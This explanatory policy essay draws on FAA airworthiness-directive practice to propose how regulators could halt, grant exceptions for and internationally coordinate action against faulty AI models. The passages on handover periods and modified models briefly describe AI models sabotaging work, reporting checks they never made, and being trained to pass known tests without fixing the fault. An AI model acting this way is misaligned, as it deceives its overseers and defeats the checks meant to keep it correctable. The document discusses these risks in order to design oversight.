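Some operators will have good reasons not to follow an order exactly. A hospital may be unable to safely stop using a program by the deadline, or an airline may have a better repair than the one in the directive. The FAA can grant exceptions without withdrawing a directive, and it usually keeps the directive in force even after everyone has complied. An AI regulator could copy much of this approach, although it would have to write most of the conditions itself.

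### Permissions under part 39

Section 39.19 of the FAA's rules allows anyone to propose an alternative method of compliance (another way to correct the unsafe condition) or a different deadline, if the result provides an acceptable level of safety. An airline normally sends its proposal to its principal inspector, the FAA official who oversees the airline. The inspector can add comments before forwarding the proposal to the manager of the office named in the directive, who decides whether to approve it. The decision can therefore draw on the inspector's knowledge of the airline and the office's knowledge of the fault. The office can also tell other operators which alternatives it has approved.

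When a grounded airplane is far from anyone who can repair it, the FAA can issue a special flight permit that lets the owner fly it to a repair facility. Some airlines have standing authority to make such flights. The agency can attach conditions, or refuse if the airplane can't make the trip safely. According to the FAA's manual, these permits are available under every directive unless the directive limits or prohibits them.

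Operators can also get credit for work they did before a directive took effect. The usual wording requires action "unless already done," but engineers can limit the credit to recent work, such as an inspection within the last 50 hours. Without credit, an airline that acted early on a manufacturer's warning might have to pay for the same work twice, and other airlines would learn to wait for the directive.

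### When the prescribed action is impossible

Suppose a directive requires mechanics to modify a pump, but the owner replaced that pump with a different make years ago. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Legal Interpretation* (Federal Register, 2016), the owner must still get approval for an alternative method of compliance, as for any other modification. This lets the FAA check whether the new pump has the same weakness and, if so, what the owner proposes to do about it.

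Many people objected when the FAA proposed this interpretation in 2011. A mechanic writing in the aviation magazine AIN argued that mechanics can tell when a directive doesn't apply. He warned that a request could wait weeks or months for an overworked engineer while the aircraft stayed on the ground. The FAA replied that part 39 already required the approval and that an interpretation could not change the regulation, which may be legally correct but doesn't address the delay.

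Careful wording can prevent some of these requests, because each directive's terms determine what it covers. If a directive covers only engines with a certain blade installed, an engine with a different blade should fall outside it.

An AI regulator would face the same choice of wording. If its order covered "every product that uses the model," a company could escape it by switching to any other model, including one with the same fault. If the order listed products by name instead, each company would need approval for its replacement model, and thousands might have to wait.

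### Temporary measures and permanent fixes

The FAA labels a directive an *interim action* when the agency may later require a better fix, for example when operators must repeat an inspection while the manufacturer designs a new part. A *terminating action* is a permanent fix that ends the repeated inspections or limits. Under the manual, engineers are to require one when inspections are too unreliable for the long term, such as when damage is hard to see or grows too quickly. Otherwise the permanent fix can be optional.

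An emergency order usually can't include a long-term fix. The manual warns staff against "bootstrapping," which means using the urgency of one requirement to skip public comment on another. An AI regulator might be justified in halting a model overnight, but that would not justify imposing a permanent redesign without hearing from the people affected.

According to the Federal Register document on the 2016 interpretation, an owner who has complied with a directive must still keep the fix in place and needs approval to change it. Ordinary maintenance that doesn't alter the fix is allowed. The document rejects the view, held by many commenters, that a directive no longer applies once the owner has complied.

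To expand a directive or shorten its deadlines, the FAA replaces it with a new one. Alternatives approved under the old directive lapse unless the new one carries them over. Removing a directive requires another rule change, normally with public comment. Under the manual, staff should not remove a directive just because every owner has complied or because no affected aircraft remain on the US registry. So in practice, individual aircraft return to service while the directive stays in force.

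### Fan blades on the Boeing 777

On February 20, 2021, a fan blade broke in a Pratt & Whitney 4000 engine on United Airlines flight 328, a Boeing 777 that had just left Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire and debris fell on nearby cities, but the airplane landed safely. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2021) explains that the engine contained the blade, but the inlet and fan cowl doors came off. The failure revealed weaknesses in both the blade and the structure around the engine.

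Three days later, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2021) required operators to inspect the fan blades for cracks before further flight. *FAA Issues Emergency AD To Inspect PW4000-112 Fan Blades* (Polek, 2021) reported that the order affected about 125 777s. The FAA called the order an interim action. An airplane could legally fly again once its blades passed inspection, but airlines had already taken the airplanes out of service. FlightGlobal reported that they were still parked months later, although the FAA had not formally grounded them. In August, Boeing asked for an exemption so that they could return sooner.

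In March 2022, the FAA replaced the emergency order with *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2022), which covers the engines. The agency addressed the airplanes in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2022) and a second directive with the same title.

| Directive | Target | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 2022-06-09 | Engine | Inspect the blades with ultrasound every 275 or 550 flight cycles, depending on the area, and with thermal imaging every 1,000 |
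| 2022-06-10 | Airplane | Install debris shields, inspect the fan cowl doors for moisture, and check the hydraulic shutoff valves within 10 days before each flight |
| 2022-06-11 | Airplane | Strengthen the engine inlet before further flight |

Strengthening the inlets would cost about $419,000 per airplane for 54 airplanes on the US registry.

Airlines asked for several exceptions. All Nippon Airways and Japan Airlines wanted the deadline to be the next revenue flight, so that they could move empty airplanes more easily. The FAA refused, and an empty airplane could get a special flight permit only after a valve check in the previous 10 days and, unless its blades were nearly new, an ultrasonic inspection within the last 275 cycles. But the agency gave credit for blade inspections that airlines had already done under three sets of Pratt & Whitney instructions from 2021.

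All Nippon also questioned the repeated valve checks, since Boeing had recommended only one check before the airplanes returned to service. On flight 328, a valve that should have cut off hydraulic fluid to the burning engine had failed to close, and pilots have no indicator for this failure. The FAA answered that a low average risk across the fleet does not excuse an excessive risk on individual flights. If a valve has already failed unnoticed, an engine fire on the next flight could become uncontrollable. The agency did agree with Japan Airlines that an airplane in storage doesn't need a check every 10 days.

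The airlines still had to wait for the FAA to approve Boeing's instructions for strengthening the inlet. It did so in May 2022, 15 months after the accident, and United expected to resume flights the following week, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA authorizes United to resume Boeing 777s* (2022). Daily Sabah reported that Japan Airlines had retired all 13 of its grounded airplanes a year earlier than planned.

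The strengthened inlet was also an interim action. In 2022 the FAA granted an exemption that gave the companies until March 4, 2028, to make further changes to the engine and the structure around it. In May 2025 Boeing asked for five more years, citing the complexity of the redesign and limited space in repair shops, according to Aviation A2Z's *Boeing and PW Seek FAA Extensions on 777 Engine Redesign* (2025). On June 16, 2026, the FAA gave operators until March 2033 but refused a request to extend the deadline to 2038. Boeing must finish its design by March 4, 2029, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Extends Deadline For Pratt-Powered 777 Mods*.

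In March 2026 the FAA also excused Pratt & Whitney from a test that breaks a fan blade at a specified point near its root with the engine at maximum speed. Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney Gets Partial Exemption For PW4000 Redesign Approval* reports that the company must still show by other means that the new design meets the rule.

The permanent fix could therefore arrive 12 years after the accident. That is a very long time, but the airplanes have flown since 2022 with stronger inlets, frequent blade inspections and repeated valve checks, so waiting is much safer than it would have been in 2021. United's fleet of these airplanes has also shrunk from 52 in 2021 to 42, two of them parked, and United may retire some before they receive the fix. Boeing's separate design deadline is a useful protection, because operators can't install the changes until Boeing has designed them.

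### Four permissions for a halted model

An AI regulator could use the four permissions below, which no regulator has adopted.

| Permission | Who decides | Evidence | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised continuation, where stopping is itself dangerous | The AI regulator, with advice from the industry's own regulator | Harm expected with and without the model, and how many errors supervisors catch | On a fixed date, such as after 30 days |
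| Time for agents to finish or hand over work | The AI regulator, for all users in the order itself | Types of task that can't safely stop halfway | After a few hours |
| Use of a modified model | The AI regulator's technical office | Independent tests of the exact version | When the model changes again |
| Return to general use | The head of the AI regulator, with published reasons | Tests for the fault and for new problems, then a limited trial | If the fault reappears |

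*Supervised continuation* divides the work as the FAA does between the inspector and the manager. A health regulator knows what happens when a hospital loses a program, while the AI regulator knows the fault. One of them should make the final decision, because otherwise each may wait for the other.

Suppose an ambulance service uses a faulty model to rank emergency calls. Each month the model ranks ten urgent calls too low, and each error will harm a patient unless a supervisor catches it. Without the model, staff would rank calls by hand, and the extra delay would seriously harm six patients a month. If supervisors catch 80% of the errors, two patients are harmed, so continuing is safer than stopping. If they catch only 30%, seven are harmed, and the service should stop using the model. The two choices are equally harmful at 40%.

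The service can measure this rate by adding invented calls with known mistakes to the supervisors' work and counting how many they catch. It should repeat the test often, because people may pay less attention after weeks of mostly correct rankings. Any automatic filter also needs regular tests, since it could stop working without anyone noticing, like the valve on flight 328. A low rate of harm across all of the model's users shouldn't be enough for the service to get permission, because most of those users may be using it to write emails.

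*A handover period* is for agents in the middle of a task. An agent moving payroll records between databases might leave some employees with two records and others with none if it stopped halfway. The order could forbid new tasks immediately and give agents four hours to reach a safe stopping point. The host would enforce the limit and block any tools not needed to finish. Nobody could review thousands of applications for exceptions in four hours, so the order should set the conditions for everyone, much as some airlines have standing authority for repair flights.

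Some faults should rule out a handover period. If the model might be sabotaging its work or attacking other systems, four more hours could make the damage worse. In other cases the agent can keep working, but its reports are unreliable. A model that reports checks it never made could easily write a false handover note, so whoever takes over should rely on the software's own logs.

*A modified model* would need approval even if its developer was sure the fault was gone. The developer would submit one exact version. Independent testers would reproduce the fault in the original model, then run the same tests on the new one. They should also try variations the developer hasn't seen, because a developer can train a model to pass a known test without removing the underlying fault.

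The delays the AIN mechanic complained about would be much more serious with foundation models. If 10,000 products each needed approval and the regulator could review 100 a week, the last company would wait almost two years. If the regulator instead approved a few repaired and replacement models for everyone, and 90% of the products could use them without individual review, the other 1,000 would take ten weeks. Giving companies credit for earlier tests would also help, if the testers could confirm that those tests used the same version and looked for the same fault.

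### Tests before the model returns

A new safeguard that blocks dangerous answers is usually an interim action, because the model still has the fault. Retraining the model may be a terminating action if it removes the fault. A safeguard can be good enough to let the model return, but the regulator should then keep testing the safeguard for as long as the model depends on it.

The number of trials needed depends on how rare the fault is. If a fault has a probability *p* of appearing in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* = 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes false reports in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks, testers therefore need about 300,000 trials without a false report. If they find one, they need about 474,000 trials in total with only that one. Hundreds of thousands of trials would be impossible with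 jet engines but may be feasible for short AI tasks. The tasks should resemble real work, since repeating one easy task 300,000 times would reveal little.

This calculation doesn't apply to attackers, who search for a request that succeeds instead of choosing requests at random. For faults that attackers could exploit, the regulator should give skilled testers a fixed time to get past the new safeguard and publish in advance what result would count as a failure. Some tests may be too dangerous to perform, such as helping someone attack a real power grid. In those cases, the regulator could accept other evidence without dropping the requirement, as the FAA did with the fan-blade test.

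Testers also need to check that the repair hasn't caused new problems, including refusals of harmless requests. The model could then return to a small group of users before everyone else, as Mythos 5 did. A company that has spent weeks on a substitute should test the repaired model before switching back, because it may behave differently than it did before the halt.

The order should stay in force against the faulty version after the repaired one returns to service. A host could restore the old version by mistake, and people can keep copies of an open-weight model for decades. Developers should retest for the fault whenever they release an update, just as an aircraft owner has to keep a required fix in place. The regulator should withdraw the order completely only if its original finding was wrong or another rule now prevents the same harm.

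### Exceptions that swallow the order

A regulator could grant exceptions to a small share of products and still leave most of the danger in place. For example, if 500 of 10,000 products (5%) get exceptions and those 500 handle 60% of all requests to the model, the order stops only 40% of the model's use. The regulator should therefore track how much each exempted product uses the model and how much harm it could do.

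Exceptions can also reward companies that failed to prepare. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, and only one has paid to test a fallback. If the unprepared hospital can keep using the faulty model while the other has to switch, neither has much reason to pay for a fallback next time. But refusing the exception could hurt patients, who didn't choose to go without a tested fallback. It would be better to grant the exception but charge the hospital for the extra supervision and require a tested fallback by a fixed date.

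Renewals need stricter rules than first requests. A company that asks for another month should have to show what it did with the last one, such as which replacements it tested and why they failed. The regulator should publish how many exceptions it has granted, why it granted them and when each one ends, while withholding details that would help attackers. Outsiders can't judge the Pentagon's exemptions for Claude, because no such record seems to be public.

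Refusing all exceptions would be simpler, but companies facing danger from a shutdown might then secretly break the order. An exception lets the regulator know where the faulty model is still running and set conditions for its use.

### Substitute models that nobody has tested

A company under pressure to comply with a halt order may switch to any available model, even an untested one. The FAA guards against a similar risk with aircraft parts by defining which replacements are acceptable. At Japan Airlines' request, the FAA added a definition to its 2022 engine directive that requires a replacement fan blade to be new or to have passed the required inspections.

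An order against a model could likewise define an eligible replacement as one that has passed the test for the original fault and worked acceptably on the product's own tasks. The maker of a shopping assistant could run those tests itself and keep the results, but someone independent should check the results for an ambulance service.

The drawback is that products will stay offline longer while companies test. When a long shutdown would be dangerous, the regulator could allow a partly tested substitute for a few weeks under close supervision. But the substitute may not be safer than the old model, because supervisors don't yet know its mistakes as they do the old model's. If they can catch most of the old model's mistakes, the ambulance service may do better to keep that model until the tests are finished.

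Automatic fallbacks make this harder to control, because software can switch a product to another model in seconds without anyone deciding that the replacement is good enough. The order should require whoever runs that software to tell the product's maker about the switch immediately, and should give the maker a short deadline to test the new model or turn it off.

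## Making the order hold across borders

An airworthiness directive is national law, but airlines in dozens of countries may use the engine it covers. The FAA cannot order an Indian airline to remove a turbine disk from an aircraft registered in India. It can tell India's aviation authority about the fault, and a treaty sets out what each country should do next. No such treaty covers AI. When the US government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, European users lost the model without any decision by a European authority.

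### The country of design and the country of registry

The treaty is the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its Annex 8 covers airworthiness. The *state of design* is the country with authority over the company responsible for a design. The *state of registry* is the country that has a particular aircraft on its register. ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* (2014), from the UN agency for civil aviation, explains how they exchange information:

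- A country that registers an aircraft tells the state of design, which then knows where to send warnings.
- The state of design sends out whatever it finds necessary to keep the aircraft safe. The official term is mandatory continuing airworthiness information, and it often takes the form of a directive.
- The state of registry either adopts this information or assesses it and takes appropriate action.
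- Reports of defects go back to the company responsible for the design, and the state of registry sends the state of design any mandatory information of its own.

The state of registry makes the final decision about its own aircraft. A country with few engineers can get help from another country or share staff with its neighbors, but it remains responsible.

### Default adoption in Europe and separate rules in the United States

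Under EASA's *Decision N° 2019/018/ED* (2019), a directive from the state of design applies in Europe from the day it takes effect, unless EASA decides otherwise. The rule covers designs that EASA has validated, or that a member state validated before EASA began work in September 2003. EASA can depart from the default by issuing a different directive or declaring that it is not adopting the foreign one (*FAQ n.19480*, 2019). So when the FAA's 2024 directive on contaminated Pratt & Whitney disks took effect, European airlines with those engines had to follow it too, unless EASA had taken one of those steps.

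The FAA also relies on foreign authorities to find faults in foreign designs, but it then issues its own directive, normally after a comment period. This lets American airlines object to a cost or a deadline, but it also means an order can bind European airlines months before it binds American ones.

EASA's default is faster, and foreign airlines still have some say because they can comment on the FAA's proposals, as Vietnam Airlines did on the Pratt & Whitney disks.

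The FAA warns other authorities before it takes major action, such as issuing an emergency directive. Staff must send an emergency directive to foreign authorities and affected American owners within 24 hours of its signing. If the FAA wants to act on a foreign design before the responsible authority does, its staff must share their data with that authority and discuss the fault and the remedy. The directive must also explain why the FAA acted alone.

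### The Boeing 737 MAX

Authorities can still disagree, as they did after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. It was the type's second crash in five months, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight control software had pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading. China grounded the airplane on March 11 and EASA on March 12. The FAA, the authority for the state of design, told other countries on March 11 that it did not yet have the data to draw conclusions, and it grounded the airplane on March 13.

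The authorities differed far more over when to let the airplane fly again. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020. EASA did its own review and followed in January 2021. It required the same changes to the airplane but temporarily banned use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. China's regulator approved the changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the airplane until January 2023.

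The case concerned a whole aircraft type, but countries are equally free to disagree about an engine. That freedom is useful when the state of design is slow to act, perhaps because it is reluctant to ground an important manufacturer's product. The same freedom can also keep repaired airplanes on the ground for years. An AI agreement would need to allow for disagreement about both when to halt a model and when to let it resume.

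### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a power that resembles a component directive. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the official text of this part of the AI Act. "Where necessary and appropriate," the Commission may request the provider of a general-purpose AI model to

- comply with basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
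- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

Only the second item requires an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission seek a withdrawal before finishing one, though a provider would probably challenge that in court. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

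If a provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from being made available on the market, while recalling it can mean getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Recalling a hosted model would probably mean switching it off for customers in the EU.

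The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. A July amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left Article 93 unchanged. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The Commission first publicly linked a possible recall to specific incidents on September 11, after reports about the behavior of OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, there seemed to be no public record of the Commission using Article 93 against a model. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers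 related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which calls technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice."

The Commission may also lack the staff to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. A small team could manage one urgent case, but it would struggle to test a repaired model, review exceptions and watch for the same fault in other models at the same time.

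Article 93 also leaves out much of what an airworthiness directive contains. It doesn't require the Commission to describe a remedy, set a deadline that suits downstream products or warn the companies that make them. Those companies can report suspected violations by a model's provider, which could help the Commission find a fault that several products share. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, so a hospital in Switzerland could keep using a model that a hospital in France had lost.

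### How EU countries adopt each other's orders

The AI Act has a procedure much like EASA's default, but it covers finished AI systems, not models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended rules. Suppose Spain's regulator finds that a hiring program breaks the law and its maker doesn't fix it in time. Spain must then restrict the program on its own market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and the other countries must also take appropriate action. If one does object, the Commission decides, normally within six months of Spain's notification.

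This procedure shows that countries can agree to act on one another's findings about AI. However, EU members share a body of law and a Commission that can settle their disputes, while the United States, China and the EU have neither in common. Three months is also much too long to wait when a fault is dangerous. EASA's default takes effect immediately, and objections come later.

### The reach of US export controls

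The June order took effect abroad without other governments having to adopt it, because it was addressed to one American company that could cut off users everywhere. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. No European authority could have kept Fable 5 running, whereas European airlines can keep flying an engine if EASA declines to adopt an FAA directive on it.

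The European Commission responded within two days. On June 14 a spokesman said it was examining the practical consequences for European users and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026). The Commission also warned that measures against AI risks should not discriminate against partners. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026)). She called for the quick adoption of measures to reduce dependence on foreign technology.

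*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly argues that a legal or political dispute inside the United States is enough to cut off British organizations, even if the US government has no quarrel with Britain. The firm adds that no British model could compete with Fable 5.

Virkkunen's complaint points to the main difference from aviation, where the FAA tells other countries about a fault so that they can protect their own passengers. The June order treated foreign users as the danger, and the letter behind it gave no facts a foreign regulator could have used to judge the model. Politics can also interfere in aviation. A working paper for the ICAO Assembly warns that political and economic measures can affect aircraft safety, and urges every country to recognize safety information from the state of design.

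There is still a good case for letting the developer's home country act alone at first. If a hosted model is helping people attack hospitals, waiting for dozens of governments to agree would prolong the attacks. But the home regulator could order an immediate shutdown and send the evidence to other authorities the same day, as the FAA does with emergency directives.

### Open-weight models

With open-weight models, the home country has much less power. It can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, and order download sites, cloud companies and businesses within its jurisdiction to stop offering or using them. Other countries can do the same in theirs. But no country can recall every copy, and some copies will be derivatives that nobody has traced.

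How much incomplete compliance matters depends on the fault. Suppose commercial hosts and large businesses handle 90% of a model's use, and all of them obey the order. If the model sometimes recommends lethal drug doses by accident, the order should prevent roughly 90% of the harm, provided the remaining users resemble the others. Many of the remaining users would also stop voluntarily once they learned of the danger. But if the model helps people design weapons, the order may prevent very little harm, because an attacker needs only one copy, and attackers are the least likely to delete theirs.

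Countries that ignore the order create another gap, because a cloud company there could keep running the model and sell access over the internet. Other countries could ban their own businesses from buying access, which would stop a hospital but not a determined criminal. Countries have more control over aircraft, since they can refuse entry to a foreign aircraft that doesn't meet international standards, and an aircraft is much harder to hide than a file.

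It may also be unclear which country is responsible for an open-weight model. EASA's decision offers a useful rule, under which a design change can have its own state of design. If a Brazilian company fine-tunes a Chinese model, Brazil could be responsible for faults that the fine-tuning introduced and China for faults in the original. The rule fails when someone publishes a modified model anonymously, because no country would then have a developer to regulate.

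### What countries could agree on

The table applies the aviation arrangement to AI. No group of countries has adopted this version.

| Aviation practice | AI version | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One country is responsible for each design | The developer's country is responsible for the model | Anonymous developers and companies based in several countries |
| Countries report which aircraft they register | Countries report which models their essential services use | Incomplete records |
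| Authorities warn one another of urgent action | The home regulator shares the fault, the affected versions and a test | Details that could help attackers |
| EASA adopts foreign directives by default | Countries adopt one another's orders automatically | No shared standards for models |
| A country can depart from a foreign directive | A country can set its own deadline or exceptions | The developer controls a hosted model |

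Countries could agree on the first three fairly soon, because these mainly require contacts, records and a secure way to exchange information. Christoph describes an international network that includes the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea and is developing shared ways to evaluate models. If its members used the same tests, a regulator in Tokyo could check a fault that a regulator in Washington had reported.

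Automatic adoption would be much harder to copy. EASA can accept an FAA directive without repeating the analysis because Europe has already validated the design and the two authorities have decades of experience with each other's certification work. Without that experience, a country would be adopting a foreign government's judgment about a model that its own experts had never examined. If such a rule had been in force in June, the EU would have had to enforce an order that treated its own citizens as a security risk.

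Temporary adoption would be safer. An order that named a fault and included a test for it could take effect in every participating country for 30 days. Each regulator would run the test and then confirm the order, change it or let it lapse. An order without such a test, like the June letter, would bind only the country that issued it.

For hosted models, a country could depart from an order only with the developer's cooperation. If a Danish ambulance service would endanger patients if it stopped using a model immediately, Denmark could grant it an exception, but the exception would have no effect if the developer had already shut the model off under an American order. The agreement would therefore have to let the home regulator keep the model available to users with a foreign exception. The home regulator should be able to refuse if keeping the model available would put people in other countries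 at risk.
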